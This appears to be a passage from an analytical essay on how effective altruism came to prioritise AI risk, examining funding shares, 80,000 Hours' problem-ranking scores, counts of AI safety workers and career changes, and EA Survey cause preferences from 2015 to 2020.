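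AI's share of the movement's money varies widely if we replace Todd's three-year average for the large AI awards with a single year's awards and keep the rest of his estimate fixed. The share is then 11 percent for 2017, 3 percent for 2018 and 15 percent for 2019, so a critic and a defender could quote very different figures that are both based on correct data.

Annual grants also leave out money that a funder has set aside. In the same review, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had decided, for the time being, to lean toward holding more in reserve instead of expanding its budgets. He tentatively expected to recommend large allocations to longtermist work, which had fewer projects ready to fund. In his companion post, Todd says Open Philanthropy had been giving less to GiveWell's charities since 2017 because it had assigned more of its money to longtermist causes, where it was being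 paid out more slowly. The reserve was not only for AI, so we can't add it to the AI total. But the share of grants in 2018 probably understates how committed the funder already was, which matters when judging whether commitment ran ahead of the published arguments.

### What to divide by

Todd had to decide who counts as an effective altruist donor. He left out people who don't give explicitly under the movement's banner, and he left out the Gates Foundation, since otherwise he might have had to include billions of dollars spent on cost-effective health programmes, pandemic prevention and climate change. He admitted that the boundary was very vague. Keeping his $40 million for AI and changing only the total gives the following:

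| What the total includes | Total ($ million) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's estimate | 416 | 10% |
| The same, plus $1 billion from donors outside the movement | 1,416 | 3% |
| The same, plus the extra $40 million Todd expected GiveWell's charities to receive in 2020 | 456 | 9% |
| The same, without US policy and scientific research | 362 | 11% |
| The same, without global health | 231 | 17% |
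| AI, biosecurity and other long-term causes only | 94 | 43% |

The last row is useful to a reader who already accepts longtermism and wants to know how the movement chose among long-term risks. In 2019 the movement gave almost identical amounts to AI and biosecurity. The first row is better for assessing the charge that commitment came first, because the critics were comparing AI with everything else the money could have done.

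Including donors other than Open Philanthropy tends to lower AI's share, since about two-thirds of the money Todd added for them went to global health. Individual donors seem to have been the least interested in AI, as Garfinkel also said in his talk. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, gave $22.7 million in 2021, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that about $1 million of it went to AI safety. So the movement's shift in funding came mostly from a few people deciding how to use one very large fortune.

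### Totals by cause area

Todd's table covers a single moment, but Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* counts grants from 2012 to the summer of 2022. They total $2.6 billion, of which about 63 percent, or $1.6 billion, went to global health. The remaining $1 billion or so was split among animal welfare, the movement's own infrastructure, and long-term risks, including AI. Maule's summary does not separate AI from the other long-term risks, so AI's share can only be a fraction of that remainder.

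When a reader asked why his 2019 total was so different from Todd's, Maule gave two reasons. Todd appears to include every grant in Open Philanthropy's database, whereas Maule excludes causes he didn't want to track, such as criminal justice reform. The excluded grants make up about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's total giving. Todd also adds guesses for undocumented money, which Maule does not. A third difference is that Todd uses averaging, while Maule assigns each grant to a single year.

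The first reason also helps explain why global health gets 63 percent in Maule's figures and 44 percent in Todd's. US policy and scientific research together make up about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's giving, and removing them from Todd's table raises global health to 51 percent. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects the dates. Maule's period begins three years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, and a share calculated over a whole decade changes slowly after a recent shift in giving.

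Timing can also shift large sums from one year to another in Maule's tally. His global health total for 2021 was about $400 million, although GiveWell had reported directing more than $500 million that year. He thought the totals differed because GiveWell's reporting year runs to the end of January, and because Open Philanthropy may have promised some of the money in 2021 and recorded it months later.

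Jacco Rubens's 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* converts everything to 2025 dollars, keeps the grants that Maule dropped, and takes GiveWell's figures from its grants database instead of its annual reports. These changes alter the totals, so differences between Maule's figures and Rubens's can't be read as growth. Rubens at first concluded that the movement's grantmaking had been declining since 2022, but he withdrew this conclusion after readers supplied missing data on Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and two other organisations that direct donors' money.

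A reader suspected that AI had been crowding out other long-term risks, so Rubens broke down Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants. He found that funding for AI had risen compared with roughly the previous five years, while funding for the rest had stayed about the same. This suggests that AI's extra funding was either new money or money diverted from causes outside longtermism. The reader was not fully persuaded, because several well-known organisations working on other global risks had shrunk.

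### Since 2021

AI safety's share did not rise much at first. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* calculates that by the end of 2024 Open Philanthropy had given AI safety about $336 million, or 12 percent of its $2.8 billion total. It counts only $46 million for 2023.

The large increase came afterwards. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Part of the jump from 2023 may reflect a change of source, from published grants to the funder's internal count. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, so AI's share rose from about a quarter to about a third. An independent tally, *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026),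 puts the funder's 2025 AI giving at $400 million. It also forecasts several hundred million dollars from other donors in 2026, although some of them, such as the OpenAI Foundation, are hard to describe as effective altruist.

Global health funding has also started growing quickly. GiveWell (2026) says in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* that it committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and may exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving is supplying $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, about as much as it expects to give to AI. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced an average of $1.75 billion a year for the following two years. Coefficient Giving's AI giving would have to grow by another three-quarters to keep pace.

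## When career advisers put AI risk at the top

80,000 Hours put AI risk at the top of its ranking of world problems in 2016, a year after Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. Publishing a ranking costs much less than making a grant, but the ranking is public and readers plan careers around it. 80,000 Hours also published its scores and explained how it produced them, so critics can check parts of the argument for prioritizing AI risk that don't appear in grant records.

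### From a blog post to first place

Staff at 80,000 Hours first came across arguments about AI risk in 2009 and were sceptical, according to Robert Wiblin, who wrote the organisation's 2017 profile of the problem. They first blogged about AI's importance for future generations in 2013 and published their first list of pressing problems in 2014. Global catastrophic risks, a category that included AI and pandemics, came third on that list, according to the organisation's 2026 retrospective, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*.

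Comparisons at this stage were rough. 80,000 Hours wrote in *Yardsticks* (2014) that nobody could practically measure the full value of solving a social problem, especially the long-run effects. It proposed comparing problems by proxies that are easier to measure.

DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, years earlier than many had expected. In April, 80,000 Hours announced a full profile of AI risk in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016). The organization's method for comparing problems dates from the same month, according to a bibliography on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

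The resulting list covered ten areas. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes the 2016 version, which put AI first and rated it over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last. 80,000 Hours "recommended" only three of the areas (AI, promoting effective altruism, and research on how to set priorities) and "sometimes recommended" the other seven.

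The organisation's later accounts mostly agree with this. In its 2025 *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 80,000 Hours dated AI's first place to 2016. But in the version of the list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted, it said it had ranked both AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016, although pandemics were not among the three areas in its higher group that year.

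### How the scores work

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the good that one extra worker or dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so the method splits it into three quantities and multiplies them:

good done by solving the whole problem × share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort × proportional increase in effort from one more worker or dollar

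80,000 Hours rated each problem on scale, solvability and neglectedness. These factors vary enormously between problems, so it scored them logarithmically, with two extra points meaning a tenfold increase. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities, so the sum of the scores ranks the problems by the good an extra worker would do.

A problem gets 14 points for scale if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point, or would save a billion years of healthy life every year. It gets 8 points for neglectedness if the world spends $10 million a year on it, and none if the world spends $100 billion. It gets 4 points for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 1 percent of the problem, and 8 if doubling the effort would solve all of it.

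80,000 Hours was reasonably confident in ranking one problem above another when their scores differed by at least 4 points, and regarded a difference of 3 points or less as a close call. It didn't believe the largest gaps, some of which implied that one problem was 10,000 times better to work on than another. It thought these gaps more likely reflected mistakes and an unpredictable future.

80,000 Hours changed its scoring method after AI had reached first place in 2016. In February 2017, the organisation announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) that it had redefined solvability, previously scored qualitatively, as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. A commenter objected that the new measure depends on current funding. If a drug costs $1 billion to develop, doubling a tiny budget achieves almost nothing, so the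 problem looks intractable mainly because it is neglected.

Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, created the original framework for the method and has been 80,000 Hours' largest donor, so the two organizations' agreement about AI provides little independent evidence.

### AI beside global health

The 2017 profile gave AI risk 15 points for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 27. For global health, Wiblin (2016), in *Health in poor countries problem profile*, gave the inputs but no scores. Applying the 2017 rubric to those inputs gives this comparison:

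| | AI risk | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years: 15 | 200–500 million healthy years lost each year: about 13 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million a year: 8 | $300 billion a year: 0 |
| Solvability | Doubling effort removes 1% of the risk: 4 | "Highly tractable", read as 10–100%: 6 to 8 |
| Total | 27 | 19 to 21 |

The range for global health's solvability comes from the February 2017 announcement, which suggested 10 to 100 percent for problems where progress is easy. Global health's zero for neglectedness is generous, since $300 billion would score about −1 if the scale went below zero. AI leads by 6 to 8 points, or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is consistent with the "over a thousand" reported for 2016.

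The AI total is easier to judge without the logarithms. A score of 15 corresponds to a risk of about 3 percent. If 100 people work on the problem, one more person adds 1 percent to the effort, and doubling the effort would remove 1 percent of that risk. Multiplying the three percentages gives roughly one chance in 300,000 that the extra person prevents the catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' conversion table, 19 to 21 points for global health means an extra worker saves about 30 to 300 years of healthy life per year.

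Most of the global health inputs are data or checkable estimates. Disease burden and health spending come from international statistics. Readers can also test the total against the cost of treatments. Wiblin put most treatments at under $1,000 per extra year of healthy life, and a few at under $100. The rubric equates one worker with $100,000 of spending, which at those prices buys at least 100 healthy years, and over 1,000 in the best cases. That corresponds to 20 to 22 points.

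For AI, only the neglectedness score was close to being based on data. The profile put 2017 spending at $9 million in the text and $10 million in the score table, a little below Farquhar's forecast of $10.5 million. The exact figure hardly matters, because even a twofold error would change the score by only 0.6 points. The estimates of the risk of catastrophe and the effect of doubling the effort were judgements that could not be checked against a track record or trial.

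To build a rubric that could compare AI with malaria, 80,000 Hours also had to judge how many years of healthy life a given cut in extinction risk is worth. It called such trade-offs "extremely uncertain" and said it didn't fully explain its reasoning, which was hard to make explicit. It scored a "serious catastrophe" as if it meant extinction. If only one in ten led to extinction, AI's score would fall by 2 points.

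AI risk ranks above global health even without longtermism. Suppose we count only the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, and that each would lose 40 years of life in an extinction. Removing a 3 percent risk of extinction would then save about 9 billion years of life, or 300 million a year over three decades. That is about the same as the annual burden of disease in poor countries, so AI's scale score falls from 15 to about 13. AI still leads because the world spent 30,000 times as much on global health as on AI risk.

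Changing the AI inputs, and leaving global health at 19 to 21, gives:

| Change | AI's total | Lead over global health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 6 to 8 |
| Annual spending of $100 million | 25 | 4 to 6 |
| Only people alive now count | 25 | 4 to 6 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 24 | 3 to 5 |
| Doubling effort removes 0.01% of the risk | 23 | 2 to 4 |
| Risk of 0.1%, and doubling removes 0.01% | 20 | −1 to 1 |

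No single change in the table puts AI below global health, though a much lower risk or much lower solvability could make it a close call. Making both changes produces a tie. That position is defensible, since Garfinkel compared AI with steam engines and electricity to show how little early effort might achieve. The scores also can't represent work that makes things worse, such as the careless policy work that Wiblin warned could encourage an arms race.

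AI's first place was less secure than its lead over global health. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k* (OmariZi), a reader asked why AI ranked above factory farming when their verbal ratings looked so similar. 80,000 Hours replied that the two scored about the same on neglectedness and solvability, but that it thought AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger. That difference in scale amounts to a lead of 4 to 6 points. Cutting the risk estimate to 0.1 percent would reduce that lead to between 1 and 3 points, a close call by the organisation's own rule.

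Sympathetic experts also disagreed about the ranking. In *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, praised the list and plotted its scores in three dimensions. He thought nuclear war and biotechnology were more urgent risks for humanity than AI, though AI might come first for a research group like his.

### What the profiles offered as support

The April 2016 announcement is about 200 words long. It cites "many experts" for the claim that machines could surpass human abilities this century, puts funding at well under $10 million a year, and names research on keeping an AI's goals in line with human intentions as the main opportunity. It refers readers to the full profile, published with it, for the reasons for and against. So 80,000 Hours published its case for AI risk in the same year that it ranked AI risk first.

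The 2017 profile is much fuller, at over 5,000 words, though about two-fifths of that is career advice. It includes all the parts of a priority argument. Wiblin illustrated the risk with an AI system told to reduce cancer. The system designs a drug that prevents the disease but kills everyone who took it years later, because people who die early enough never develop cancer. The example shows how a system could cause a disaster by meeting a badly specified goal, but not how likely this is.

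Wiblin relied on a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists for the timing. More than half of those who answered thought there was a more than 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050. Only 29 answered, and people who find the question interesting may be more likely to respond.

Wiblin graded the investigation "medium-depth", meaning staff had interviewed at least five people with relevant expertise and looked closely at one or more key uncertainties. The global health profile was only "exploratory", although it could draw on GiveWell's research. At least five of the people consulted about AI already worked in the field or funded it, including Bostrom, Tallinn and MIRI's director, Nate Soares. The AI profile covers sceptics mainly through links to their writing. They include the economist Robin Hanson, who expected machines to overtake people too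 gradually for any single actor to gain great influence.

Wiblin conceded that 80,000 Hours wasn't the best-qualified judge and that experts had no consensus. He answered that nobody needs to be certain of a fire before buying insurance. This is a good argument for spending something on AI risk, but it doesn't show that AI should come before other problems, since the same argument applies to pandemics and nuclear war.

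The case for putting AI first therefore depends on the scores, and their two most important inputs have the least support. Wiblin stated the 1 to 10 percent risk and the 1 percent solvability without showing how he reached either. A critic could dispute both numbers and work out what would follow if they were wrong, but could not check his reasoning for errors. The profile counts as a written justification only if it is enough to state each premise without defending it.

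### How the ranking became career advice

The 2017 profile gave readers reasons to work on AI risk and advice on how to do it. Wiblin put technical research first, especially for people who could complete a doctorate at a leading computer science department, because the field had "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers". He also recommended strategy and policy research at places like FHI, and government jobs that might later let people influence AI policy.

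Readers without those skills could work in management, accounting or communications, roles that Wiblin thought people undervalued and that made up about half of a typical research organisation. They could also persuade others to join the field, or earn money and donate it. For donors, his first suggestion was the Long-Term Future Fund, and he disclosed that 80,000 Hours' parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism, ran it.

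By 2017, 80,000 Hours was already directing readers of its ranking to particular employers. The profile describes ten organisations and links to their vacancies, and 80,000 Hours kept a longer list of every group it knew was working on AI safety. It later built a job board, which also advertises jobs in global health and other lower-ranked areas. Readers could apply for individual coaching on which problem to choose and how to find work on it.

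80,000 Hours later made technical AI safety research a "priority path", one of the most promising careers it had identified, according to the EA Forum. It then added expertise in AI hardware to the list, followed by information security. Its new 2026 career guide calls AI the key thing to focus on today.

80,000 Hours allowed for personal differences by suggesting that people add up to 4 points to the score of a problem that suited their skills and motivation. Taken literally, that could cancel AI's lead over factory farming but not its lead over global health. The organisation treated the scores more loosely, writing that the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median, and that a large community should spread its people over several problems.

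### Dropping the numbers

80,000 Hours updated its scoring framework in October 2019, and at some point it stopped scoring the list numerically. In August 2022 it replaced the AI profile with Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), which it called its longest and most in-depth profile. Hilton's profile put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10 percent, and 2020 spending on reducing the worst risks at around $50 million. On the old rubric, the higher risk would add a point and the higher spending would subtract 1.4. If doubling the effort still removed 1 percent of the risk, the total would be 26.6, almost the same as the 2017 score.

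Vasco Grilo, who had earlier analysed Open Philanthropy's grants, publicly asked 80,000 Hours to be more transparent about its rankings. Of about 3,480 people who answered the 2022 EA Survey, 58 percent said the organisation had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism. Grilo thought a ranking with that much influence needed a fuller explanation, including whether it combined the personal ratings of staff and advisers and, if so, whose ratings it used and how it weighted them.

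Arden Koehler, 80,000 Hours' website director, replied that there was no formula or vote. The starting point was the previous list, which reflected earlier research and the views of Todd, Lempel and Wiblin. Koehler surveyed staff and outside advisers, discussed the results with colleagues and then made the final decision, which gave Koehler's own views "an outsized influence". 80,000 Hours had only two research staff and did not publish the surveys. Readers could find reasons in the individual profiles but could not reconstruct the order from them.

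Koehler also explained that 80,000 Hours had moved away from numerical scores because they looked misleadingly precise and staff didn't think the underlying estimates "were actually driving our views". This makes the 2017 scores less useful as a record of why AI came first. They show what the organisation was willing to defend in public, but its staff may have ranked AI first for other reasons and found numbers to match. But Koehler said the published framework's criteria of scale, neglectedness and solvability still substantially shaped the ranking.

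Grilo suggested building a new model from the factors that actually drove the staff's views. Koehler was unsure this deserved priority and expected the new model to have the same problem of false precision. Another reader asked how 80,000 Hours weighed advisers' expertise against whether they shared its values. Koehler said it ideally wanted both, and that the usual obstacle was finding credible experts willing to give their time. People who shared the organisation's values tended to be keener to help.

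## How many people moved into AI safety work

In late 2018 Garfinkel guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety. Benjamin Todd estimated, in figures published by 80,000 Hours, that about 430 people within effective altruism alone were working on AI in 2019. The estimates differ largely because Garfinkel was counting people who worked on the problems directly, while Todd was scaling up the answers of survey respondents who had ticked AI as one of the causes they worked on.

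### Counts of researchers

The earliest staff numbers are Farquhar's, from the same AI Impacts post as his spending estimates. They add up to about a dozen people at the end of 2016. MIRI was the largest group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5.

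The count of a dozen is well below the total because it leaves out FHI and the universities, for which Farquhar gave no headcount. He knew of more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, but most were tiny. Outside MIRI, FHI and the three companies, they spent about $2 million in total, or around $45,000 each on average, which would rarely pay for a full-time researcher. Some of their members, including a new group at Yale studying the global politics of AI, worked for little or no pay.

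Garfinkel's figure, from two years later, covers technical safety and governance, but only work "with an eye towards very long-term impacts". He warned that the number depended on how one counts. Later guesses for full-time technical researchers alone were about 50 in 2020 and under 100 in 2021. Todd estimated off the top of his head that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022. 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people were working in 2022 to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90 percent range of 100 to 1,500.

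The field clearly grew several-fold after 2016 and was still small in 2021. The counts cover too many kinds of job to give an annual growth rate. Later attempts to reconstruct the missing years don't help much, because they typically assume that each organisation's staff grew by the same number every year from its founding.

### From survey answers to 430 people

Todd used the 2019 EA Survey, in which respondents rated their own engagement with effective altruism from 1 to 5. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* defined level 5 as heavy involvement, such as leading a local group or working at an aligned organisation. Level 4 included activities such as attending one of the movement's conferences or applying for career coaching. Todd calculated that AI made up 18 percent of the work that level 5 respondents reported, more than any other cause, and that global poverty made up 6 percent.

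Respondents could tick several causes, so the raw percentages added up to more than 100 and Todd scaled them down. Suppose one person ticks only AI, and another ticks AI, rationality, movement building and cause prioritisation. Both work on AI, but AI has two of the five ticks, so its normalised share is 40 percent. If each person instead had one vote to divide equally among their causes, AI would get 62.5 percent. Because of the scaling, more than 18 percent of level 5 respondents must have done some work on AI, but the ticks don't show how many hours they spent on it.

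Todd got 430 by applying the 18 percent to about 2,350 people, whom he took to be everyone at level 5. In October 2021 he corrected this, because the figure of roughly 2,300 covers levels 4 and 5 together. It comes from Rethink Priorities, which had 926 survey respondents at those two levels and estimated that they were about 40 percent of all such people, implying a total of 2,315. In one check behind the 40 percent estimate, 11 of 28 people in a chat group shared by three of the movement's organisations said they had taken the survey. Level 5 alone had 456 respondents, which implies 1,140 people at the same 40 percent rate, and 18 percent of those is about 205.

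The correction therefore halves the estimate for level 5 but hardly changes the combined estimate for levels 4 and 5. Todd had looked at the level 4 answers and found them very similar to the level 5 answers, though slightly less longtermist. Eighteen percent of 2,315 is about 420. The wider group is also better for measuring career changes, because many of the people whose changes Todd's organisation had tracked rated themselves only 4, as he noted in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021).

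The 40 percent sampling rate is a bigger source of doubt. The total would be about 280 if the survey reached 60 percent of highly engaged people working on AI, and about 560 if it reached 30 percent.

### Why both numbers can be right

Even 280 is far more than Garfinkel's "fewer than a hundred", which included people outside the movement. Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as working on AI. In its careers report on the same survey, Rethink Charity (2019) says the question covered causes that people were "researching/studying/working on". A volunteer, an accountant at MIRI or a student could therefore tick AI, and roughly a third of respondents at the higher engagement levels were students.

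Only 13 of the 1,206 people who answered the survey's question about skills had at least three years of work experience or graduate study in AI technical safety, while 103 had that much experience in machine learning. Scaling up the 13 at the 40 percent rate gives about 33 people. This probably undercounts technical researchers, because many respondents skipped the question and the three-year minimum excludes recent arrivals.

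Rethink Priorities also estimated that about 505 people at level 5 worked for effective altruist organisations, across all causes. If 18 percent of their work was on AI, that is the equivalent of about 90 people, including support staff. This crude estimate leaves out researchers at companies and universities who had little to do with the movement, but it is close to Garfinkel's figure.

Garfinkel's number is the better guide to how much research was under way. The corrected figure of 420 is more useful for measuring the shift in careers, because it includes people who had committed to AI and were still training.

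### Career changes recorded by 80,000 Hours

The 2020 EA Survey left out the question about current work, so the 2019 answers describe a single point in time. 80,000 Hours' records of career changes give some dates. It counts a "significant plan change" when someone reports that 80,000 Hours caused them to change their intended career in a way they think will increase their lifetime impact. It had recorded 1,854 of these by November 2016, mostly through online tools, workshops and surveys of its readers, according to its *End of year update on plan changes* (2016). Many were small. Pledging a tenth of one's income to charity could count, as could deciding to learn programming.

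In October 2015, staff began rating each change 0.1, 1 or 10, based on how much extra good they thought it would do. The weighted total across all causes rose from 149 in 2014 to 320 in 2015 and 911 in the first eleven months of 2016.

AI safety first appears in the records in 2015, when 80,000 Hours decided that the shortage of technical AI safety researchers was one of the community's most pressing. It published a review of the career and looked for suitable people. Its annual review (80,000 Hours, 2016) reported finding 46 who had studied a relevant technical subject, worried about existential risks, wanted to become AI safety researchers and had changed their plans because of its advice. That was about four times the number of researchers Farquhar counted at MIRI and the companies. But 80,000 Hours claimed credit for only two resulting jobs, one at a leading AI company and one at a Cambridge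 University centre that studies existential risk.

The highest-rated changes show the same lag between plans and jobs. Of the 32 changes rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, four were into AI: two into safety research, one into building up the field and one into graduate study of machine learning. Half of the 32 were moves to effective altruist organisations, where some people may also have worked on AI. In October 2016, 80,000 Hours began asking people which problems they planned to work on, and 26 percent of the 415 who answered included AI risk. More chose economic empowerment (37 percent) or health (36 percent) in poor countries, although AI had reached the top of the organisation's ranking months earlier.

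The jobs seem to have followed in 2017. That year the number of changes rated 10 rose from 19 to 50, and 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) puts AI technical safety and other AI roles first among the destinations of the people who made them. The weighted total also doubled, from roughly 1,200 to 2,400, but it is a poor measure of how many people moved, because staff had just introduced ratings of 100 and 1,000, and the eleven people who received them were worth 2,000 points at face value. In 2018 the weighted total fell and 80,000 Hours missed its growth target.

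Garfinkel's impression fits these dates. In his 2018 talk, he said that quite a few people had moved into AI or begun to consider it, especially over the previous couple of years, and that this had happened more with AI than with most other causes.

The 80,000 Hours records are a poor measure of AI's share of career changes because staff rated each change partly by whether the person was heading for one of the organisation's top problem areas. After 80,000 Hours ranked AI first, a move into AI could get a higher rating than before, so AI's share of the top ratings could have grown even if no more people had moved into AI.

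### What an adviser's records leave out

The records also can't show what people would have done without the advice. 80,000 Hours relied on its users to say what had caused their decisions, and most had several influences. One Harvard student in the 2016 review had planned to go to medical school but switched to AI safety. She had read the organisation's articles and attended its workshop, but she first met the ideas through the university's effective altruism group, and her professors had reassured her that the path was practical. She thought her plans would have been very different without 80,000 Hours, which may be true but can't be confirmed.

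Some career changes would have happened later anyway. A lawyer who left his firm for the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated a 75 percent chance that he would still have been in his old career without 80,000 Hours, falling to 50 percent in five years. By his estimate, part of the advice's effect was to make him move sooner.

The records include Garfinkel, the best-known critic of the published arguments. He was about to graduate from Yale with no firm next step when he met Wiblin at an event. Wiblin, whose organisation was steering people toward the field, later told him to take AI risk seriously and recommended *Superintelligence*, which makes the main argument. Garfinkel read it before he entered the field, and went on to work at the Global Priorities Project and then in the Yale group on AI politics.

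To measure its own effect, 80,000 Hours would have needed to follow similar people who never received its advice. The lack of this comparison matters less for dating the shift, because a person who would have gone into AI safety without the advice still went into it.

### Whether careers led the money

AI's share of highly engaged people's work in 2019 was nearly twice its 10 percent share of the movement's money. Todd's figures allow the same comparison for other causes:

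| Cause | Share of work | Share of money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 10% | $93,000 |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 13% | $249,000 |
| Biosecurity | 4% | 10% | $427,000 |
| Global health and poverty | 6% | 44% | $1.4 million |

The last column divides Todd's funding estimate for each cause by his headcount, which covers levels 4 and 5.

AI's share of people is larger than its share of money almost entirely because of global health. When global health is excluded from both totals, AI has 19 percent of the people and 17 percent of the money. The difference is therefore little evidence that careers moved toward AI before money did.

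Global health receives so much money per person because most of the people who do the work are outside the survey. Donations to GiveWell's charities pay for bednets, medicines and local staff who may never have heard of effective altruism. Grants for AI safety mostly pay researchers, and in 2019 a large part of that small field belonged to the movement. The engagement scale widens the gap further, because respondents could qualify for level 4 by seeking career coaching, and the main provider of coaching was recommending AI. Someone who quietly gave half their salary to malaria charities might rate themselves a 3.

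Organisations' statements at the time suggest that funding was available but there were too few people to hire. Todd argued in 2015 that funding for longtermist work was growing faster than the number of people interested in doing it. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), leaders of the movement's organisations rated their shortage of talent at 2.8 out of 4 and their shortage of funding at 1.5. Only 37 people took part, and they worked on several causes, but MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI were all represented. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd still used AI safety as his example of a field with spare money and too few people skilled enough to hire.

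Many people wanted the jobs, though. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Charity counted 607 respondents who had applied to effective altruist organisations or planned to work at one but had never done so, and 207 who were working at one. Todd explained that employers needed particular skills and had little capacity to train anyone. He thought a new graduate without such skills might find it slightly harder to get a job in 2020 than in 2016. If he was right, many of the 18 percent who chose AI did so before the field could employ them.

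The dates don't clearly show that careers shifted before funding did. 80,000 Hours was recruiting would-be researchers in 2015 and 2016, while Open Philanthropy was making its first AI grants. The number of people moving into AI safety work jumped in 2017, the year of the OpenAI grant. A shortage of qualified people would also have limited how much funders could usefully give, in which case AI's 10 percent share of the money partly reflects how few people there were to fund.

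## Which causes the community and its leaders preferred

Global poverty was still the highest-rated cause among effective altruists in 2020, a year after Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant and four years after 80,000 Hours ranked AI first. But support for AI work had been rising since 2015 and was strongest among the people most involved in the movement. In 2020 a group of the movement's leaders thought AI should get 28 percent of the movement's resources, about twice its estimated share at the time.

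### Who takes the EA Survey

Most of the evidence about members' preferences comes from the EA Survey, which anyone can take. Nobody has a list of effective altruists, so the organisers can't draw a random sample. The volunteer group .impact, which later became Rethink Charity, ran the early surveys. In its write-up of the 2015 survey, it said it had looked for effective altruists in the places where it knew how to find them, and warned that respondents were unlikely to be representative.

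The group .impact first released the 2015 survey only on the movement's Facebook page and told members not to share it. This let it compare these respondents with people who arrived by other routes. The two sets differed in gender and diet, but .impact found no statistically significant difference in their top causes. That is mildly reassuring, although the comparison leaves out people who never saw the survey or ignored it.

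Blogs and organisations, including Slate Star Codex, 80,000 Hours and Animal Charity Evaluators, helped to spread later surveys. If a blog whose readers worry about AI sends more respondents one year than the next, support for AI safety will appear to change even if nobody's opinion has. The organisers can watch for this. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022), for example, gave readers a separate link for sharing the survey so that the organisers could track where respondents came from.

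The samples are large for such a small movement, with 2,352 self-identified effective altruists in 2015, 2,601 in 2018 and 2,513 in 2019. Their size reduces random error but not the bias from who chooses to respond. Some respondents also skip the questions about causes. According to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 94 percent of the 2018 sample rated at least one cause, but only 81 percent did in 2019.

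There was no survey in 2016, when Karnofsky made AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours ranked it first. The surveys from November 2015 and 2017 can show that opinion changed in between, but not whether members changed their minds before or after the two organisations acted.

### Which years are comparable

In 2014 respondents could only mark each cause yes or no, but since 2015 they have rated each one on a five-point scale. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 1 means the cause should get no resources, 2 that it should get some but isn't a priority, 3 that it deserves significant resources, 4 that it should be a near-top priority, and 5 that it should be the top priority.

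AI and global poverty have been on the list every year, but the other options have changed. In 2015 and 2017 there was one option for far-future causes other than AI. In 2018 the organisers replaced it with biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, and added mental health. In 2020 they dropped an option for improving rationality and added two more, for building the movement and for broad longtermist work.

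Adding options to a survey distorts counts of top causes more than ratings. Someone who picks a single top cause may switch from AI to biosecurity once biosecurity is on the list, but someone who rates every cause separately can still give AI a 4. Average ratings of AI and poverty are therefore the best series to follow over time. Totals for all long-term causes aren't comparable between 2017 and 2018, because the 2018 survey offered more of them.

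The organisers published many of these results as charts. The table gives figures where the organisers stated them in the text, and otherwise shows which of the two causes ranked higher.

| Year | Average rating | Named as top cause | Rated top or near-top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Poverty above AI | Poverty 37%, AI under 9.4% | – |
| 2017 | Poverty above AI | Poverty 41%, AI 16% | AI about 45% |
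| 2018 | Poverty above AI, both between 3 and 4 | Poverty first, AI second (22.6% of men, 9.3% of women) | Poverty 65%, AI 31–48% |
| 2019 | Poverty first, AI third | Poverty first, AI third | Poverty 62%, AI 44–49% |
| 2020 | Poverty first, AI joint second | – | – |

Rethink Priorities reports that the average rating of global poverty fell steadily from 2015 to 2020, while the ratings of AI and animal welfare rose. The gap between poverty and AI therefore narrowed, but it did not close.

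The top-cause percentages should be read with more caution. The 2015 figures are shares of everyone sampled, possibly including people who skipped the question, so the apparent rise in support for poverty as the top cause between 2015 and 2017 is weak evidence of a real change. In 2018 and 2019, about 16 percent of respondents named several top causes, although the survey told them to choose one.

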